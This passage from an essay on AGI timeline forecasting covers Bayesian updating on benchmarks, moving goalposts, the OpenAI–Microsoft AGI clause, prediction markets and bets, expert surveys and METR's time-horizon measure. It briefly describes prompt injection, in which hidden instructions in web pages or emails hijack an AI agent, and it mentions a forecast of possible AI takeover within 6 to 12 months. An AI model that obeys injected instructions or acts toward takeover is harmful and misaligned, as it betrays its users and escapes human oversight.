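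A new test for the same definition is often an improvement. *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, suggests judging replacement tests by a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who called a theory progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions and degenerating if they only explain away failures. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits to fit observations they already had. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Newton's followers also added an unseen planet, but they calculated where it should be, and in 1846 an astronomer looked there and found Neptune.

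By this standard, the successive versions of ARC-AGI are legitimate. Each came with an account of what AI still lacked and new puzzles to test for it. A critic who responds to every success by saying that it isn't real understanding, but never describes what would be, fails the standard because no result could count against the claim.

But even when a new test is excellent, the result on the old one still counts. When the essay appeared, leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra did well on it within months. Someone who looked only at the current version would always see AI doing badly and never notice how quickly it had come to do well on earlier ones.

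There is a serious argument for giving a test less weight after a machine passes it, though this is the change that most resembles an excuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2017 that the first impressive tasks machines manage will be the ones whose difficulty we overestimated the most. Suppose experts expect five tasks to take 20 years each, and the tasks really take 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 years. The experts are right on average, but when machines manage the first task after 4 years, progress looks five times as fast as expected. The correct conclusion is that this task was easier than it seemed, and anyone who shortened their whole timeline by a factor of five would be badly wrong.

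The defence gets weaker each time someone uses it. If AI had managed all five tasks within 12 years, the experts couldn't explain it by saying they had overrated the first. They would have overrated tasks in general, and should expect the remaining obstacles to AGI to be easier than they look too. A sceptic who has said that chess, translation, the bar exam and the Turing test each turned out not to need intelligence ought to wonder how much of a lawyer's or a programmer's work needs it.

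### What would justify a lower weight

In the Bayes' rule example, a passed milestone raised the forecaster's probability of early AGI from 30% to 53%. Suppose she then decides the test was easier than she thought, and the chance of a pass if AGI is late should have been 0.7 instead of 0.3. A system now passes in 49 of the 70 late futures instead of 21, and still passes in 24 of the 30 early ones. Her probability of early AGI falls to 24/73, or 33%, so the revision has removed most of the effect of the pass.

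She can't justify this just by pointing out that a system passed, because her 0.3 should already have allowed for the chance that the test was easy. For example, she might have thought there was a one-third chance that the test was easy, with a 0.7 probability of a system passing even if AGI was late, and a two-thirds chance that it was demanding, with a probability of only 0.1. The weighted average is 0.3. A pass does make it more likely that the test was easy, but the 53% figure already includes that.

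To lower her estimate further, she needs evidence about the test other than the pass itself. She could find out how the winning system works, whether it had seen the questions in training, or whether it still succeeds on reworded questions. If she learns that the test was easy, her estimate should be 33%. But if she learns that it was demanding, a system would have passed in only 7 of the 70 late futures, and her probability of early AGI should rise to 24/31, or 77%. Before she investigates, these two estimates average out at 53%, so she can't expect the investigation to favour her original view.

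Yudkowsky's reactions to Deep Blue and AlphaGo show the difference. He thought Deep Blue mostly showed that a computer could play chess with techniques that don't generalise. AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go professional in 2016, had learned much of its skill with neural networks, and he took that as a sign that existing methods would go further towards general intelligence than he had expected. He judged both programs by how they worked.

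A forecaster can also check herself by asking what she would have said if the system had failed. If the test was always easy, with a 70% chance of a pass even when AGI is late, then a failure would lower her probability of early AGI only to 22%, instead of 11%. Suppose she planned to discount a success but not a failure. Using her original 45% chance of a pass, her probability of early AGI would average 0.45 × 33% + 0.55 × 11%, or 21%, which is below the 30% she started with. She would be expecting to lengthen her timeline before she had seen any result. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they blame the test for every failure and treat every success as a breakthrough.

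Giving the Turing test less weight passes these checks. The effect of the persona, the judges' stated reasons and ELIZA's score are all evidence about the test that doesn't depend on GPT-4.5 having passed, and two of the three were public before it did.

### When money depends on the definition

Companies can gain or lose a lot depending on how AGI is defined. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim.

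The charter's definition was too vague for a contract worth so much. According to documents reported on by The Information in December 2024, the two companies agreed in 2023 that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure but has little to do with intelligence. A company might make $100 billion from a narrow system that everyone needs, while a system as capable as any person might earn little if several competitors sold the same thing.

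OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft also gained rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including those developed after AGI. The panel addressed OpenAI's conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to decide what "AGI" meant.

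In April 2026 the companies removed most of the reason for having a panel. OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft will have a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison infers from the quoted wording that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone.

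Companies still have other reasons to move the goalposts nearer. Investors have valued AI companies partly on their promises of AGI, and a company that seems to be first can attract customers and staff. Chen and colleagues argue that commercial interests can also move the goalposts farther away, because industry leaders ask for perfect reliability or instant learning, traits that make a product profitable but that no employee has. Critics have reputations at stake too. These incentives don't show that any particular claim is false, but a forecaster should give little weight to a company's announcement of AGI unless it comes with results that outsiders can check.

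### Whether any milestone could serve as an alarm

Even if people agreed on good tests and sensible weights, there would still be no "fire alarm" for AGI, Yudkowsky argued in 2017. He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When students sat with two actors who pretended not to care, they reported it 10% of the time. People can see the smoke, but they don't want to look foolish by reacting alone. An alarm solves this because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too.

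Eliezer Yudkowsky expected every sign of approaching AGI to be visible but open to dispute. People had already named mastery of Go as a sign that AGI was near, but once AI mastered it, they could say that Go was easy. He also thought experts wouldn't see AGI coming until it was very close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one.

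At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers who thought AGI was far off to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other a score of 80 or 90% on the Winograd schemas. The second prediction was correct, but programs reached 90% only about a year after the two years ended. He concluded that people who couldn't say what AI would be unable to do within two years shouldn't be confident about the next ten.

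Events have supported part of his argument. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* observes that machines have now done many of the things people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent, including playing Go and passing a Turing test, but most people did not conclude that it was. The arguments over the *Nature* commentary suggest that even AGI might not be an alarm everyone accepts.

His historical examples are one-sided. Experts have also expected breakthroughs far too early, as Papert did with vision, so their predictions have been wrong in both directions. People can also respond to danger without an alarm, as Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in a 2021 reply. Evidence about climate change built up over decades, and many people took it seriously without any single event that everyone recognised as the signal. By May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, it was no longer embarrassing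 to worry about AI in public, and hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Yudkowsky's argument is also about what a crowd will agree on, but a forecaster can revise a timeline without that agreement. He changed his mind because of AlphaGo, while denying that it could serve as an alarm. A milestone that half the field dismisses can still be a good reason for one person to shorten her timeline, provided she decided beforehand how she would interpret it.

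In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who are sceptical of AI companies' claims, reject the idea of a decisive moment. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and it changed the world almost at once. They argue that neither would be true of AGI. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that he knew AGI when he saw it and that o3 was AGI, while other people saw a marginal improvement.

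They think every kind of definition fails. If AGI means outperforming people at most valuable work, we can't test for it in a laboratory, because whether a system can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients. If AGI means thinking as people do, we would have to understand how the system works inside. If it means high test scores, companies will build systems to get high scores. They conclude that we could recognise AGI only in retrospect, after decades of businesses learning to use it. Electricity and computers took that long to spread, and even during the Industrial Revolution annual growth averaged less than 3%.

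This argument is strong against planning around a company's announcement but weaker against forecasting AGI, because a threshold can be arbitrary and still be worth predicting. A pension fund needs to know how many people will reach 65, even though nothing special happens to the body on that birthday. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition specifies prices and percentages, so researchers could check whether it had been met without waiting for the whole economy to change.

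The slow spread of past technologies is also weak evidence about automated AI research, the milestone that matters most to forecasters with short timelines, because an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks in AI research, such as the cost of computing and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas, but they admit that they could be wrong and that AI might greatly speed up its own development. They want early warning systems for that possibility. Although they criticize milestones, they would need some for these systems, because someone would have to specify in advance what AI must do to trigger a warning.

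## What happened when people put dates and stakes on milestones?

Forecasting sites and people who bet on AI already have to specify in advance what a machine must do, because scores or money depend on it. Good resolution criteria state the task, the pass mark, the deadline, what evidence counts and who settles disputes. Both sides accept these criteria before anyone knows the result, so the loser can't claim afterwards to have meant something harder.

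Vague criteria only postpone the argument over whether a milestone has been reached. Someone on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, opened a market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* that would be settled by whether industry experts agreed it had happened. One user refused to bet on those terms because they considered industry experts biased, and asked for a testable definition.

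Precise criteria have a different weakness. They reflect what their author considered a good test when writing them, and progress in AI can make that choice look odd within a few years.

### Metaculus's "weakly general" AI

The best-known example comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, where a user called Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date of the first system to meet four conditions. The original wording, under the more ambitious title Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, described them as easy for a typical college-educated person. The system must:

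- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as one called Winogrande;
- do as well as the 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

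A single "unified" system has to do all this, so four separate programs bundled together don't count. The system should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or name the objects on the screen while it plays. A public demonstration or a credible statement from the developer is enough to settle the question. If people dispute the result, the author and two AI experts of his choice vote.

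The Winograd clause was almost out of date when the question opened in January 2020, because a program had reached 90.1% on the standard sentences two months earlier. Within a few years, models also passed 90% on Winogrande, a larger and harder test.

AI has also passed the mathematics mark. OpenAI reported a score of 700 out of 800 for GPT-4 in 2023, and 600 was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016. But the limit on training data now excludes nearly every strong model. Companies train on most of the public internet, which contains plenty of old SAT papers, and they rarely disclose what they used. The limit was a sensible precaution against memorised answers in 2020, but it makes little sense for models that can solve new problems far harder than anything in the SAT.

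The Turing test clause refers to a contest that last ran in 2019 and never awarded its silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, argued that this clause was the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, with judges trying to expose the machine. GPT-4.5 has since been judged human more often than real people in five-minute conversations, but in some years the Loebner judges had about 25 minutes. Somebody would have to recreate the contest to find out whether today's models could win it.

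Montezuma's Revenge was a famous problem for programs that learn by trial and error, because the player has to do many things correctly before earning any points. By 2020 programs could play it well, but only after billions of frames, while 100 hours of play at 60 frames a second is about 22 million. The most relevant recent evidence comes from other games. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, and that Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours of play. Such a model might manage Montezuma's Revenge too, although that game requires well-timed jumps and Pokémon gives the player unlimited time to decide. One bettor on the Manifold market gave Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" rule as his reasons for betting against weak AGI by the end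 of 2025.

Metaculus also has a harder question, on the first "general AI" system. According to the copy on Longterm Wiki, the system must have general robotic abilities and pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send images and audio. The table compares the medians for the two questions, using several copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and, for July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions.

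| Date of the copy | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |

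Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, although AI improved a great deal in that time. The passage of time without the milestone being declared met is enough to explain this. In August 2025, forecasters put a quarter of their probability before 9 January 2026, half before 19 April 2027 and three quarters before 5 June 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before 26 July 2026, when the milestone had still not been declared met. Removing that 36% and scaling up the rest moves the median to July 2029.

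The actual median was almost a year earlier than that, so forecasters had probably become more optimistic about the time remaining. The calculation is rough because more of the probability may have been near the start of each interval, which would make the July 2029 estimate some months earlier, and because the forecasters were not all the same people.

The wait may continue for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities. No company would gain much from training a model without SAT papers or testing its best model on a 1980s game. The resolution date therefore depends partly on whether anyone runs the tests and how strictly the author and his two experts read the rules. When the Manifold market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. A forecaster who treated each later median as evidence about AI would have lengthened her timeline for no good reason.

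### Three bets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky had argued for years about whether AI would improve fairly smoothly or in sudden jumps. To test their views, they made predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, with mainly their credibility as forecasters at stake. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, another Manifold market, quotes the predictions. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold.

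Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think won gold in July 2025 with 35 out of 42 points (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). Gold was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky's view at least 67%. If no AI system had won gold, Christiano's view would have risen only to about 52%, because neither of them thought gold was likely (the probability of no gold was 0.92 on Christiano's view and 0.84 on Yudkowsky's).

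Christiano thought it would be best to choose the "hardest problem" after seeing the paper, but he committed to a rule in advance. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either of those cases, problem 3 would count instead.

The exception mattered in 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five of the human contestants managed. Problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selected problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. AlphaProof also took up to three days on some problems, far longer than the students had. In 2025 the AI systems that reached the gold standard all failed on problem 6. Several systems then got perfect scores of 42 in July 2026, a few months after the deadline.

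In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study trends in AI, offered to bet against people with short timelines. Their milestones for the start of 2026 included high scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, gold at the olympiad and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away. Barnett conceded in March 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, and Besiroglu did the same that December. They had underestimated how quickly AI would improve on the tests, but no robot has met the dishwashing milestone yet.

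The third bet is still open. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks at the end of 2024. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. On the money alone, Brundage should have accepted only if he thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000), though he may have had other reasons, such as drawing attention to the question.

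Three of the tasks are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. If AI did the other seven tasks but none of these three, Brundage would still lose. Even if Marcus was too strict when he counted no successes in September 2026, AI would have to make a lot of progress in the remaining 15 months for Brundage to win.

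### What AI researchers expected

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading conferences for their forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which 352 people answered (21% of those invited). They expected AI to reach 20 of 32 milestones within ten years, a period that has now ended. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared the survey's median forecasts with what had happened. The table gives five of these forecasts, with more recent results where available.

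| Task | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | AlphaStar reached the top 0.2% of players in 2019 but did not beat the best |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only about 50,000 games | Mid-2024 | Not reached when Asterisk published |
| Transcribe speech in many accents as well as a person | 2026 | Reached in 2022, according to Asterisk |
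| Match the top students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper in late 2025; the best student had 90 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | Arguably reached in 2026 |

The researchers' predicted dates were a little too early for games and decades too late for mathematics. Cotra counts more than a dozen open questions that AI agents answered in 2026 with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Some of her readers doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the papers themselves, but the survey task was only to prove the theorems.

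The researchers also didn't correct the mathematics forecasts much as the date approached. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it. Todd acknowledges that he underestimated progress too, having given AI a 7% chance of managing this by the end of 2027.

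The surveys also ask for the date of "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, gives the dates by which researchers thought it 50% likely:

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
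| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Different wording gives very different dates. In the 2024 survey, the forecast for when machines would be able to do every occupation was 2098, 56 years after the forecast for every task. That gap is hard to defend, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey, reports a gap of 69 years (2047 and 2116). In 2022 the gap was more than a century.

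Nobody knows exactly why the gap is so large. Perhaps people asked about tasks think of writing and coding, while people asked about occupations think of nurses and priests. Neither date alone can represent what AI researchers believe, and a forecaster who quotes only one is choosing between two different answers.

Survey results also depend on how analysts process the replies. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so the analyst has to fit a curve through these points and then combine everybody's curves. A respondent who says 10% within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50 has not named a date for 50%, and the analyst has to read it off the curve. Differences in fitting and combining may be why some publications give 2060 instead of 2059 for the 2022 survey.

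Comparisons between surveys are safer because the questions hardly change. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2022. But the respondents are different people each time. Only 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied, and it probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to invite.

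### How accurate other forecasters were

Superforecasters did worse than AI experts at predicting AI benchmark results in a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Four of the questions it later scored concerned AI tests, including MATH, MMLU and olympiad gold. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the AI experts. The median superforecaster expected olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030.

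The institute's newer panel made the same kind of error. Todd joined it in August 2025 and forecast a top score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult competitive-programming problems. His forecast was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, he expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI reached 94% in September 2026.

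Todd thinks one of his mistakes was to expect scores to rise by similar amounts each year. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, adding another two points would take a score of 10% only to 12%. But the first score doubled, and the same rate of progress would raise the second to 20%. Scores can't keep doubling once they pass 50%. He had also set his forecasts about halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, in case the faster one didn't last.

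Forecasts about AI's effects on the world have often erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger follows the "loudest" public predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Olympiad gold was the only success. The four failures had all expected too much too soon:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- It would write 90% of code by 2025.
- It would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
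- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Five widely publicized predictions are a poor sample, and those about code and agents were less wrong than the one about radiologists. Todd finds that AI company heads' predictions were usually only a little early, and that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Revenue has also grown faster than most people forecast. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. However, AI has not had the large effects on employment and economic growth that would accompany AGI under most economic definitions.

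Cotra's forecasts for 2026 did better than most, perhaps because she covered a single year and set an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave each easier task an 80% chance of being done by December and each harder one 20%, so she expected five successes out of ten. By 13 August she judged that AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest olympiad problem, and that it could probably write a simple visual novel game. She thought it had beaten her prediction about a publishable mathematics paper "in spirit". No AI had organised a wedding, and it was unclear whether one had organised a child's birthday party.

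If successes arrive evenly through the year, Cotra should have seen about three by then, and she saw three or four. She thinks AI is reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted, but the count alone is too small to show that.

### Two people who changed their minds

Cotra is better known for a 2020 report that used estimates of the human brain's computing power to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of about 2050. In August 2022 she raised the chance by 2036 to 35% and moved her median to about 2040. By Bayes' rule, going from 15% to 35% requires evidence that is about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

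Little of that came from milestones. Her top-ranked reason was a new view of what AI would need to do to be transformative. She had assumed it must be able to do almost everything a remote worker can, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon do the rest. Scores on some benchmarks had also risen notably faster than forecasters predicted, and deep learning had gone two years without stalling. She treated both as reasons for a modest change, but admitted that the benchmark results might deserve more weight than she gave them.

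Barnett explained his change in *Updating my AI timelines*, in December 2022. He had believed that language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which one mistake can ruin everything after it. Using ChatGPT persuaded him that this was not much harder than summarising a document, which models could already do fairly well. His other reasons included:

- his own statistical model, which gave a median of 2037;
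- the chance that AI would speed up AI research;
- larger training budgets than he had allowed for;
- the fact that nearly everyone else's timelines were getting shorter.

He also cut his estimate of the delay from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10. His new median estimate was 2047 for the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30% or something equally significant happens.

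Barnett did not think ChatGPT had major new abilities. He had tried GPT-3 earlier, but he had never been good at prompting it, and its replies were often incoherent. Someone better at prompting could therefore have seen the same evidence months earlier. A forecaster can miss a milestone because nobody has yet prompted the model well enough to show it.

Both had written down what they saw as the main obstacle, so they could tell when it had shrunk. In 2022 Cotra also wrote that she had not yet seen a model train on various video games and then learn to play a new one decently within a few hours. The Pokémon results come closer to this than anything available at the time, but guides to those games are widely available online.

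### Why other timelines barely moved

The researchers' median AGI date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, while AI mastered Go from scratch, learned to write from raw text and began to produce working code. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives a more direct test, because it resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in late 2019. They now expected several near-term milestones sooner, but their median date for high-level machine intelligence went from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change in that median was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that better news about milestones had no visible effect on the AGI date.

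The demanding definition helps to explain why the dates are late. If machines have to beat people at every task, one unsolved task, such as washing an elderly person, can delay the date regardless of progress in mathematics. But the definition can't be the whole reason that the dates stayed still for six years and then moved so quickly. It was the same in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, yet the median fell by 12 years between them. The main event in that period was the release of ChatGPT, which can't do physical tasks.

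Some forecasters may have expected the successes but not considered them strong evidence about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert and nine years earlier than the public. Superforecasters still expect AGI in 2047, so they must think most of the difficulty will remain after AI can do a day's programming. Cotra has similar doubts about her own milestones. She chose tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI, so she doesn't think that beating the milestones should "mechanically" raise her probability of more extreme events in 2026.

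Forecasters who distrust a test have good reason not to change their AGI date because of its result, but their distrust doesn't excuse a wrong forecast of that result. Superforecasters who thought olympiad gold was irrelevant to AGI could still have predicted when it would happen, but they were off by ten years. Their benchmark errors were mostly in one direction, which suggests that they were slow to learn from earlier results. This evidence is weaker than the number of benchmarks implies, because the same acceleration in 2024 raised most of the scores, and a forecaster who missed it would have been wrong about all of those at once.

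The survey medians have also moved earlier each time, by 2, 12 and 5 years. A good forecaster's revisions should have no predictable direction, but this pattern is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four and each survey asked different people. The timing of the 12-year move is more suspicious. By the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, GPT-3 had already been available for two years. Barnett's experience suggests that many researchers learned what such models could do only when a product made it obvious.

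Cotra described one reason people may be slow to revise their timelines. A large revision invites others to ask why their earlier view was so wrong, while a small one lets them hope it was right after all. She suspected this was holding her back, but she also knew that most of her friends had short timelines, which pushed her toward shortening her own.

The same complaint came up again in late 2026, when METR published a report on progress inside Anthropic and many people shortened their timelines. In his November newsletter *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi argued that many of them were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace of development. He has a point, although a forecaster who distrusts companies' claims about themselves learns something when outsiders confirm them. Zvi also thought some people were now overcorrecting by treating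 superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Christiano, who had given olympiad gold an 8% chance, was among those predicting very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

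## Which milestones would shorten timelines now?

Many of the people who shortened their timelines in November 2026 were reacting to an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research. Almost two years before, Steve Newman, whose criteria for good milestones appeared earlier, had called the size of that speedup the most important question. He doubted that anyone outside the leading AI companies could see the answer, so he listed signs that the public could observe.

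### Newman's indicators of early 2025

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman described the slowest and fastest routes to AGI that he could make a good case for, then looked for differences between them. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people at more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow route, AI has disrupted some industries by 2035 but left the world recognisable. On the fast route, AGI could arrive around the end of 2028, but not much sooner without several lucky breakthroughs. If the world was on the fast route, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

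| Newman's indicator | Verdict in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving on hard questions with clear answers | Met |
| The same methods work on questions without clear answers | Not met |
| Agents carry out tasks lasting many hours | Met on tests, much less so in everyday work |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and resists trickery | Unproven |
| Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts | Partly met |
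| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Met |
| At least one major breakthrough a year | Outsiders can't tell |

AI easily passed the first of these milestones, the superhuman scores Newman had hoped for on very hard tests such as FrontierMath. By September 2026, AI could solve nearly all of FrontierMath's problems. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In the same newsletter, Zvi called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing.

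Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. A program can check a proof, for example, but not an essay. METR included some harder-to-check tasks in its latest tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

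Robustness is harder to grade. Newman was thinking partly of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page or in an email hijack the AI agent that reads them. OpenAI said in December 2025 that this problem, like scams against people, would probably never be fully solved. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found early in 2026 that AI agents often made silly mistakes that would be obvious to someone who barely knew the project.

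AI has spread beyond enthusiasts, since OpenAI and Anthropic could not otherwise have reached a combined revenue of $100 billion a year by July. But Newman's standard was AI that adapts to a job as a new employee does, without users having to rearrange their work around it. In May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a record score for working alone would not persuade American companies to hand control to AI. Newman would not treat all such reluctance as a sign of slow progress, because regulation or entrenched interests could delay adoption without delaying AI research. But he thought inertia might also mean that AI was still too inflexible.

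Spending is the simplest indicator to grade, because the largest technology companies have kept steeply raising their data centre budgets. But it is weak evidence by itself, since it reflects what investors expect rather than what AI can do.

Newman wanted each year to bring a breakthrough as important as reasoning models, and preferably a method that let AI learn continually. Companies now keep their best methods secret, so an outsider can't easily say whether 2025 or 2026 brought such a breakthrough. If neither did, AI's rapid progress on checkable tasks suggests he overestimated how many breakthroughs that progress required. It is weaker evidence about how many are needed for progress on other tasks.

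### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of whether agents can handle long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measure worked until November 2026. The test suite had more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program could grade each one.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4 hours. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times, so it uses an expert's estimate.

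The AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that here falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the fit uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to 20. One way to write the curve is:

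p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. The gap was similar for a real model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% time horizon of roughly 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of just over three hours.

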